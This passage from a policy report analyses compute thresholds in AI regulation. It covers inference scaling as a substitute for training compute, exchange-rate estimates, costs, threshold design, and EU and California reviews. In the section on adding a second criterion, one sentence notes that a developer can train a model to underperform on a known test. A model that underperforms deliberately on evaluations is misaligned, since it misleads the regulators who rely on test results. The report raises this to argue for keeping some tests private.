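where C is training compute and I is the inference compute spent on each task. A threshold limits only C. Suppose b is 10 points and c is 7. A user who spends 100 times as much on each task gains 14 points, which would otherwise take 25 times the training compute. A model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP would then match one trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, unless users of the larger model also spent more per task.

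### Capability bought at deployment

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference could break the whole strategy of governing AI by training compute. He uses 0.7 as a rule of thumb for the ratio of c to b, so four orders of magnitude of inference compute are worth 2.8 of training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times its usual inference compute and performs like one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which he rounds to 10^27. That is above every threshold in force, but under the law it would still count as a 10^24 FLOP model.

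Few people could pay for this on every question. Ord expected the danger to come first from someone who spends perhaps 100,000 times the usual amount on a few important tasks. He saw the main obstacle as the plateau that many methods reach, after which more inference adds nothing. He thought developers were quickly raising these plateaus, because OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as its small model o1-mini. This is weak evidence about old models, since o3 was a new model and o1-mini might have gained nothing from the same amount of compute.

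Counting inference compute toward the legal threshold would not easily solve the problem. Ord points out that a training threshold identifies dangerous models, whereas a combined threshold would depend on how each person uses a model. He also considered a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, but he thought it would make the rules more complex and the boundary less clear.

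*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argued that inference complicates thresholds but that regulators need not abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. This is a good defence of the EU's relative test, but a weaker one of the American state laws, which address a fixed level of harm. If extra inference makes every model more capable, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can become able to cause that harm while still far behind the most capable models.

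### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ord's example depends on how much training compute extra inference can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated this before reasoning models existed. They used data from several techniques, including tree search in the board game Hex and repeated attempts at programming problems. For each technique, they drew curves connecting combinations of training and inference compute that give equal performance.

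A curve of equal performance is roughly L-shaped when training compute and inference compute per task are plotted on logarithmic axes. Around the bend, a developer can use less of one and more of the other. Along one arm, extra inference no longer makes up for less training, because the model's performance has plateaued. Along the other, extra training no longer reduces the inference needed, because the model already uses the minimum, such as a single attempt. Villalobos and Atkinson count a tradeoff as efficient if reducing one kind of compute by an order of magnitude requires increasing the other by less than six orders of magnitude.

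The table gives their estimates. The last column applies them to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

| Kind of task | Extra inference (orders of magnitude) | Training saved (orders of magnitude) | Performs like a model trained with |
|---|---|---|---|
| most language tasks | 1 to 2 | about 1 | 10^25 FLOP |
| sequential reasoning, or easily divided tasks | 2 to 3 | about 2 | 10^26 FLOP |
| cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP |

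Ord's example is therefore plausible only for tasks whose results are easy to check. Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect many economically important tasks to qualify, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. So a threshold could be a reasonable guide to a model's general ability but not to its hacking ability.

The last row is also the least certain. It extrapolates a curve for programming problems over twice the range of the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in it. On an easier mathematics test, repeated attempts stopped helping. When a model could submit only ten of its programs, extra inference could replace about one order of magnitude of training compute, using 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. In Hex, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took about 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute at low levels of play,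 and the tradeoff disappeared as play became perfect. Combining techniques can save more training compute, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected savings of two or three orders of magnitude at most unless answers were easy to check.

These estimates may also be too high for current models. Villalobos and Atkinson thought the leading models of 2023 used much less inference compute than they could have, because companies wanted to serve many users cheaply. Reasoning models already use much more by default, so multiplying their inference compute again may bring a smaller gain.

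### A test on newer models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used newer data to test the exchange between training and inference compute. He did the work in a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and separately ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. These limits are meant to prevent dangerous capabilities, so a large gain from inference would defeat their purpose even if the ranking of models stayed the same.

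Ruiloba Portilla combined test results from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He used four tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the models generated. He averaged the ten best scores in each band, first across all models and then within groups of models with similar training compute.

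Average scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens on every test and for every half-year of releases. At any token budget, models with more training compute scored higher. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests the token budget that gave the best score grew over time. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

These plateaus are weaker evidence than they appear. Each band contains different models, so a flat average doesn't show that any single model would stop improving if it used more tokens. Some models may write long answers because they find the questions hard. Ruiloba Portilla also acknowledges that the analysis leaves out repeated attempts with filtering. Villalobos and Atkinson found their largest tradeoff between training and inference compute with that method.

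His main figure for the exchange rate contains an arithmetic error. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He calls this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The actual ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

A token count doesn't measure compute either, as he notes, because a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. Under Hoffmann's rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so the 14.4-fold increase in tokens takes 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more. If this is right, replacing training with inference takes less inference compute than Ruiloba Portilla concluded, and less than Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders of magnitude.

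Comparing models from different dates could bias the result in either direction. If the smaller models are on average a year newer and methods improve threefold a year, their effective compute is only 3.3 times lower than the larger models'. The extra tokens then replaced about half an order of magnitude of training, and replacing a full order would take about twice as many orders of magnitude of inference. If the smaller models are a year older, the true exchange rate is about a third lower. The groups are also half an order of magnitude wide, so two models in groups one order apart could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders. The data therefore can't establish whether one order of magnitude of training is worth 0.7 or 1.4 orders of inference.

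OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so release date does not confound a comparison between them. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller one uses 3.6 billion, so their compute per token differs by a factor of only 1.4. From the same proportional increase in tokens, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models gain more from additional tokens on harder tests, although these gains are estimated from only two reasoning settings per model.

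He concludes that training thresholds are still useful but should allow for gains from inference. Their usefulness is well supported if they are meant to rank models. For a fixed limit such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, however, even the ordinary trade of more inference compute for one order of magnitude less training compute matters, because users could match the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model on many tasks without breaking the limit.

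### A thousand uses or a billion

Developers pay for training once and for inference with every use. Leaving out post-training, total compute is roughly

total compute = 6ND + 2NTd

where N is the number of parameters, D the training tokens, T the tokens per answer and d the number of answers. Ord gives the same formula without the factors of 6 and 2. The next example compares two invented models that give equally good answers. The smaller one uses 30 times as much compute per answer, near the middle of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks.

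| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 300 billion |
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Tokens per answer | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| Inference compute per answer | 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP | 6 × 10^14 FLOP |
| Total after a thousand answers | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Total after a billion answers | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP |

After a thousand answers, the smaller model has used a tenth as much compute as the larger one, because inference is still a negligible share of either total. The totals are equal after about 520 million answers, which a service with 300 million users asking one question a day would reach in less than two days. After a billion answers, the smaller model has used almost twice as much. A company with that many users therefore has a strong reason to train the larger model, but a small group with a few hundred questions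 does not.

The smaller model's compute, as counted toward the legal threshold, stays at 10^24 FLOP however many answers the model generates. A training threshold is therefore more likely to cover a capability when companies offer it to the public than when only a few people use it.

### Who can afford it and how far it spreads

At Clark's prices, training costs about $700,000 for the smaller model and $7 million for the larger one. A thousand answers from the smaller model would cost about $12, or $120 if the chips worked a tenth as efficiently as in training. Anyone who downloads or steals the model's parameters pays only for the answers. Even at Ord's 10,000-fold increase, a 1,000-token answer would take 10 million tokens and cost about $1.40 at the efficiency of training, so a billion such answers would cost $1.4 billion.

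These sums support a point Ord added in his later version. He had first argued that high inference costs make open-weight models less dangerous, because users have to pay for the capability themselves. That is true for anyone who wants to use a model on a large scale. But someone who needs a model for a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each one, which makes more models capable enough for that purpose.

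A capability spreads more slowly when it needs a lot of inference compute. If each task needs 100 times as much compute, a company's chips can do only one percent as many tasks at once. Ord expects that the first systems to match people at a job may therefore cost more than the people do. Safety researchers could study these systems, and officials could see demonstrations, before employers adopted them widely. Access also becomes less equal. In early 2025, OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version of its service that used the most inference compute.

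How long these effects last depends on how fast prices fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in response to Ord, that the burden may be temporary because the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running Artificial Analysis' index at a given score falls 73-fold a year at the median score level, or 27-fold using a weighted average that excludes an outlier. At these rates, a capability that costs 100 times too much for ordinary use becomes affordable in 13 to 17 months. At the fourfold yearly fall in Ord's ARC-AGI forecast, it would take more than three years.

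Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, after about three years companies could run as many tasks as before even if each needed 100 times as much compute. A regulator who finds that a capability is still expensive should therefore treat the delay as time to prepare.

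Inference is also harder to locate than training. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, but a company can spread inference across many data centres. Ord expects this to weaken export controls on chips, monitoring of data centres and rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers.

### Inference that trains the next model

Developers can also use inference to make training data. A model that reasons at length, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, produces better answers than it usually would. Training on those answers can teach a new model to give them without the extra reasoning or attempts. The improvement is stored in the new model's parameters, so unlike capability gained by using more inference at deployment, it requires no extra compute each time the model is used.

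The simplest version creates more high-quality text for pre-training, which Ord thinks would mainly let the old kind of scaling continue. A bigger change would come from repeating the process, an approach called iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way. In each round, a model played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of positions to choose stronger moves than it would have chosen without searching. Training then adjusted the model to predict those moves, and the improved model guided the search in the next round.

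The final version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Most of the program's strength beyond human level still depended on search during inference, but the rounds of training had given it professional-level play without search. If language models improved in the same way, users would get a much more capable model at the same price per answer.

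Go has clear rules and a definite winner, which makes training much easier. Ord warns that with language models the process might soon stop working, need ever larger models, or succeed only in fields such as mathematics and programming. His later version adds that nobody had yet seen a company use it successfully for language models, which he takes as a reason for caution.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are in place. Inference is getting cheaper, and models are shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size Hoffmann's rule recommends. But companies also make models smaller to serve ordinary users cheaply, so the trend is weak evidence that anyone is running the loop.

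Whether a threshold captures this kind of progress depends on whether the law counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model starts at 10^24 FLOP. In each round it generates a trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generation takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 6 × 10^22. If the law counts both, as the EU's does for private data, the model passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the 35th round. If the law counts only the training, as California's does on a literal reading, the model needs about 1,650 rounds to reach California's threshold of 10^26, compared with the roughly 1,160 rounds AlphaGo Zero went through.

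Ord thinks perhaps the most important consequence of such a loop is that it could shorten the time until AI transforms society. He also warns that companies could improve their models this way without outsiders knowing, because he reads the EU's act as requiring oversight only once a model is on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines reduce that risk for models meant for release, since providers must give notice when they expect to exceed the threshold. The rules are less clear for models a company keeps for its own use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) cites a legal analysis finding that the act also applies to AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but he adds that nobody has worked out what the resulting duties mean for inference.

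### What the laws require

No current law imposes duties based on inference compute at deployment. Ansari finds no such duty in the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order or the UK's emerging code of practice. California, New York and Illinois also count only training compute.

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues defend leaving inference compute out of the threshold. They argue that users apply inference-time techniques after the developer has finished, so a threshold aimed at developers should not cover those techniques, although a combined measure might be useful in some contexts. This argument fits a company that builds its own search system around someone else's model. It is less convincing when the developer sells a setting with longer reasoning, because the developer then controls the extra compute and knows how much it adds.

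Erben and colleagues would count inference that developers build into training, but their framework leaves out general-purpose synthetic data. They point out that such data requires compute to train the model that generates it, to generate the data, and to train on it. The first two are difficult to count when a developer discards most of the samples.

According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for models with systemic risk requires developers to account for inference compute. Developers should therefore test a model above the training threshold in ways that reflect what users can achieve with larger inference budgets. The developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, even if a larger inference budget would bring it to the same level of capability.

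## How to choose a threshold and revise it

A regulator can get from a log-x chart to a compute threshold in eight steps:

1. State the aim, which is either a level of capability or the few most advanced models.
2. Plot score against the logarithm of training compute for models released in the same half-year.
3. Read the slope and the scatter.
4. Convert the aim into a band of compute.
5. Count the models above each possible threshold in that band.
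6. Compare the count with the number of models the regulator's staff can examine.
7. Add a second criterion to correct some of the errors.
8. Fix a rule for revising the threshold.

### Stating the aim

No single threshold suits both the American state laws and the EU's act. The state laws are meant to cover models that can cause a fixed level of harm, while the EU's act is meant to cover the most advanced models, whatever they can do. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment on a draft of the California Report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agreed with the report that AI models and their risks vary enough to need different policies with different inclusion criteria.

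Erben and colleagues add that a regulator who only wants to learn what is coming needs to examine the first few models that reach a new level of capability, and missing the twentieth does little harm. But a regulator who wants to prevent attacks has to worry about the twentieth model as much as the first.

### From the chart to a band of compute

The models on the chart should come from the same half-year because methods keep improving. If efficiency triples every year, models trained with the same compute but released six months apart differ by a factor of 1.7 in effective compute, or 0.24 orders of magnitude. Over three years the difference grows to a factor of 27, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the chart would mix the effect of better methods with that of more compute.

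Suppose the aim is to cover every model that scores at least 60 on some test, and the fitted line reaches 60 at 10^25 FLOP with a slope of 10 points per order of magnitude. The line alone would put the threshold at 10^25. But individual models lie above and below the line, and in this example the scatter has a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two thirds of models fall within 8 points of it. Dividing by the slope converts the scatter into compute:

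doubt in orders of magnitude = scatter ÷ slope = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8

Since 10^0.8 is 6.3, the band runs from 1.6 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A model at the bottom of the band has a 16 percent chance of scoring 60 or more, and a model at the top has a 16 percent chance of scoring below 60.

Uncertainty of this size is realistic. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency, which is 1.6 orders of magnitude, or about 0.8 on either side of the midpoint.

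More careful accounting of compute would hardly narrow the band. An independent error of a factor of two in each model's compute would increase the uncertainty only from 0.8 to 0.85 orders of magnitude. The slope matters much more. With a slope of 20 points per order of magnitude, the same scatter leaves an uncertainty of 0.4 orders. With a slope of 3 points, it leaves 2.7 orders, which would make a threshold nearly useless for this aim. The slope is also uncertain, because half a year produces few models. With 20 models spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, its standard error would be about 2 points per order of magnitude.

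The scatter also makes it harder to detect developers who underreport their compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. In this example, if a developer reported only a fifth of its true compute, its model would appear 0.7 orders of magnitude too far left on the chart. It would then seem to score 7 points higher than expected, which is within the ordinary scatter.

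### Wrongly caught and wrongly missed models

To see how the scatter affects a threshold, suppose developers have released 65 models with the following amounts of compute, and their scores follow a bell curve around the line.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Number of models | Average score | Share scoring 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 30 | 50 | 11% |
| 3.2 × 10^24 | 20 | 55 | 27% |
| 3.2 × 10^25 | 10 | 65 | 73% |
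| 10^26 | 5 | 70 | 89% |

About 20 of the 65 models reach 60. The next table compares thresholds at the bottom, middle and top of the band.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models caught | Rightly caught | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^24 | 35 | 17 | 18 | 3 |
| 10^25 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| 6.3 × 10^25 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

The middle threshold is set where the fitted line reaches the target score, but it misses more than twice as many models as it wrongly catches. Many more models lie below the threshold than above it, so even a small share of them adds up to several capable ones. Reading a threshold straight off the line leads to this error whenever small models outnumber large ones.

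The best threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a capable model compared with examining a harmless one. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^24 catches five additional capable models and 15 additional harmless ones. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile if the regulator would rather examine three harmless models than miss one capable model.

### How many models a threshold catches

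In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models would exceed various compute thresholds. They assumed that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the next two years. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when the models in each order of magnitude of size together received about ten times as much compute as those in the one below. This implies about the same number of new models in each order of magnitude below the largest.

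The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two forecast columns are cumulative, and the last counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 by year-end | Above 10^26 by year-end | Within one order of magnitude of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
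| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

According to these medians, raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 delays growth in the number of models covered by about two years. The higher threshold covers 47 models at the end of 2027, about as many as the lower one covered at the end of 2025.

Kumar and Manning checked their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 percent interval. This is a weak test, because they fitted the method to data from those years and the intervals are wide. For models above 10^24 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 13 to 44 and the actual count was 19.

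The first year of the real forecast looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI's inventory had 33 models above 10^25 by about mid-2025, which was already just inside the interval for the end of that year. At least three models (Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 and Grok 4) had estimates above 10^26, and three is the bottom of the interval. There seems to be no reliable public count for late 2026 to compare with the forecasts of 77 and 24, because the leading companies no longer disclose enough. The European Commission receives notifications from providers and could publish a far better count than outsiders can make.

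These numbers also differ from the number of models with legal duties. The forecast includes models released only in China and perhaps image and video models that the EU doesn't treat as general-purpose. It leaves out models that other companies have modified. It relies on a database of notable models, so its medians are probably too low, though less so near the frontier.

### What the regulator can examine

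The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began in August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If a thorough evaluation took one person a year and half the staff did nothing else, the unit could examine 18 models annually. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 17 above 10^26. On these assumptions, the unit could examine every new model only if the threshold were 10^26.

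The AI Office need not examine every model that carries duties. Providers do their own evaluations and report their own incidents, and the office can choose which reports to check. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI says regulators should focus on the few providers developing the most capable models. The office can do this by examining those providers first, without changing the threshold. Limited staff is therefore a better reason to examine fewer models than to exempt the others from their duties.

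### Adding a second criterion

A capability test is the most direct way to correct the errors of a compute threshold. In the example, the threshold of 1.6 × 10^24 catches 17 capable models and 18 others. Suppose a short test correctly flags 90 percent of the capable models and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. Testing all 35 would leave about 15 models rightly caught, 4 wrongly caught and 5 wrongly missed. The threshold of 10^25 alone wrongly catches 3 and misses 8, so combining the lower threshold with the test misses fewer capable models and wrongly catches almost the same number of others, but it requires running 35 short tests.

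A revenue test identifies companies that can afford to comply, but does little to identify dangerous models. If half the 35 models belonged to companies above the revenue limit, and revenue were unrelated to capability, the test would remove half of the capable models along with half of the others.

California's law, the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (California Department of Technology), lists some practical qualities of a good definition. Developers should be able to tell early, preferably before training, whether the law covers them. The definition should also be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify who meets it. The table applies two of these standards to the main options.

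| Criterion | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | yes | with access to records | wide scatter in capability |
| Capability tests | no | with access to the model | results depend on harness and inference budget |
| Company revenue | yes | from audited accounts | says little about the model |
| Training cost or company spending | roughly | with access to accounts | changes with the price of chips |
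| Number of users | no | partly | overlooks models with few users |

Regulators can get early notice from compute but not from capability tests, which supports Heim and Koessler's proposal to use the two in sequence. A developer can train a model to do badly on a known test, so the regulator needs to keep some of its tests private.

Several proposals in American states use spending instead of revenue. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours limited regulation, describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold. The bill applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and have at least one model that cost $5 million or more. Unlike SB 53's revenue limit, a spending limit would also cover a start-up with no sales yet.

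A proposed California ballot initiative goes further. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would create a commission to regulate companies that exceed limits on measures such as valuation, capital raised or spending, and that also have AI systems above a capability threshold that the commission would set. A capability threshold comes closer to measuring the danger, but developers would find it harder to predict whether the law covers them.

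The number of users measures how many people a failure could affect. It suits harms that grow with use, such as flawed advice given to millions of people. A threshold based on it would miss a model that a company uses only internally, or one that a single group uses to plan an attack. The Joint Research Centre has commissioned a study on reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

The regulator can also correct individual errors by designating models that the threshold missed and letting providers rebut the classification of models that it wrongly caught. The EU allows both, so its threshold doesn't need to be as accurate as one in a law without them. But the Commission can't designate a capable model it doesn't know about, and nobody had to report the models that the threshold missed. Rebuttal is difficult before training because, as Erben and colleagues point out, the provider doesn't yet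 have a model to test. The provider can still compare the planned design with existing models.

### Fixed, falling and frontier-relative thresholds

The two aims require revisions in opposite directions. Let A be the factor by which efficiency improves each year and g the factor by which the largest training runs grow. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, after t years the threshold should be

for constant capability: 10^25 ÷ A^t

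for a constant distance from the frontier: 10^25 × g^t

After two years with A at 3 and g at 4.5, a threshold that holds capability constant falls to 1.1 × 10^24, while one that tracks the frontier rises to 2 × 10^26. The table repeats the calculation with faster efficiency gains, which don't change the frontier-tracking threshold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold for constant capability after two years (FLOP) | Gap between the two thresholds |
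|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 180-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 730-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2,000-fold |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 | 5,200-fold |

The faster rates may be the right ones for a law about a fixed level of harm. Such a law has to account for the least compute needed to reproduce a dangerous capability, and followers probably catch up faster than the frontier advances.

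A falling threshold soon becomes impractical. At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, so the law would cover university groups and small companies. Kumar and Manning counted 54 models above that level by the end of 2023. A falling threshold would also cover old models trained with inefficient methods. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and would exceed the threshold in the sixfold row, although it is no longer considered advanced. Erben and colleagues suggest that a falling threshold might need a condition on when the model was developed. That condition would exempt old models, but the law would still cover small developers.

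A frontier-relative threshold moves with the largest training run. A threshold set one order of magnitude below Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would cover GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 but not GPT-4 or Llama 3.1-405B. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this kind of threshold will cover 14 to 16 new models each year. The actual count varied more between 2020 and 2023, from 7 to 19, but was still far steadier than the count above any fixed threshold.

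The weakness is that one company's run can move the threshold for everyone. If a developer trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 2.5 × 10^26, and most other developers would no longer have duties under it. Erben and colleagues warn that this makes planning harder and gives leading companies a reason to time their disclosures to influence the threshold. They suggest using the trend across frontier models instead of the single largest run.

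A fixed threshold is the easiest to plan for, but it serves neither aim for long. It covers more models every year, including many that are no longer advanced, while developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. A threshold based on the frontier trend seems the best choice for the EU's aim. No compute threshold can keep serving the state laws' aim for many years, so their drafters will eventually have to rely more on capability tests.

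### The proposal to raise Europe's threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think the lower figure would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. The Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025 as the work of outside experts, and its editors state that the recommendations are not the Commission's position.

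The summary proposes reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on the number of models it covers, recent gains in capability and evidence about efficiency. The chapter on setting the threshold leans towards continuous assessment by a dedicated body, which could build expertise and respond quickly to a breakthrough. Scheduled reviews with the option of an extra one would combine the two approaches. At fourfold to fivefold annual growth, the largest runs roughly double in six months, so each review has to anticipate that increase. Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds, because training runs take two to six months and a developer should not be surprised by a change partway through.

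Their forecast of the number of models shows why a review should rely on actual notifications. For dates between August 2025 and August 2026, the forecast ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25, which is too wide for a regulator to plan its staff around.

Erben and colleagues name two developments that could undermine their approach. One is that developers might keep improving existing models through post-training that needs little compute. Capability would then rise while total compute barely changed, which they say would invalidate compute-based governance entirely. They saw no sign of this when they wrote. GPT-5's gains from post-training have since given some cause for concern, but developers have also greatly increased the compute they use for post-training, so capability gains are still far from independent of total compute.

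Efficiency might also improve faster than training compute grows, which would create pressure to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues assumed that compute was growing faster, though they called the measurements very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency improves sixfold a year, which would mean it is already outpacing compute growth. This matters less for ranking models than the study implies. If every developer becomes six times as efficient, the models with the most compute still tend to be the most capable. The ranking fails when some developers become much more efficient than others, so reviews should measure how much efficiency varies between developers as well as its average rate of improvement.

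### The case against raising it

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP could remove the presumption from some of the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and that GPT-5 very likely took less. If those estimates are right, neither model would exceed 10^26 by training compute alone, although GPT-5 was among the best models when OpenAI released it. The totals under EU rules could be higher, since they also include compute used to generate private synthetic data. But a threshold meant to cover the top 10 to 20 models should not depend on that additional compute to include one of the top few.

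Errors are also more likely to be corrected under the lower threshold, because a provider has a reason to contest being wrongly included but no reason to report being wrongly left out. Older models are a more serious problem for the current threshold, but the Commission can accept rebuttals for them quickly because better models now exist for comparison.

Raising the threshold would save providers work, which matters most to smaller European companies, but by Kumar and Manning's forecast the relief would last only about two years. A better compromise may be to keep notification at 10^25 and reserve the Commission's thorough evaluations for models near the frontier. If the duties are too heavy for models far behind the frontier, making the presumption of systemic risk easier to rebut would help their providers without also exempting a model like GPT-5.

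### Europe's unfinished review

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, and it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider reform of digital rules. It planned to brief the member states in September 2025.

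In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported, based on an internal note, that the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In October, *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the threshold as 10^25.

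The delay has also made the proposed number less current. Erben and colleagues expected the threshold to rise with training compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year. If 10^26 was right in October 2025, the same reasoning would give 4 to 5 × 10^26 a year later. If the Commission adopted 10^26 now without a rule for further changes, it would soon face the same dispute again.

Enforcement has meanwhile begun with the old threshold. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has defended the act's ability to keep up with the technology and pointed to advice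 from a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to the news site Arab48. The answers could give the Commission better evidence for a review than the public estimates outside researchers have to use.

### California's recommendations

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. As of August, the state's list of agency reports showed nothing filed (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

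The department must consider the practical qualities already described, international standards, and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. It must also align with a federal definition, if one exists and fits the purpose of the law. The criteria favour compute over capability tests, because developers can predict compute before training and outsiders can verify it from records. The main reason to look beyond the current number, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025), is that DeepSeek's models fell below 10^26 in 2025 and more efficient methods could put other risky models there too.

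The department can only recommend, so a new threshold needs a new law. California has considered faster arrangements. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the bill's definition of covered models every year by regulation (California Legislature). An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. Legislators later removed this power to address objections to the bill, and raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million (later analysis by the California Assembly, 2025).

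Requiring a law for every change protects developers from sudden revisions, but it is slow for a number that depends on fast-moving technology. If a recommendation takes a year to become law, the largest training runs may grow 4.5-fold in that time. The legislature could keep control and speed up revisions by writing the formula and its limits into law and letting the department update the number each year.

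*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The state may soon change much more than the threshold. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature applied those standards to every developer, the compute threshold would matter less for basic duties and would mainly determine which models get the closest scrutiny.
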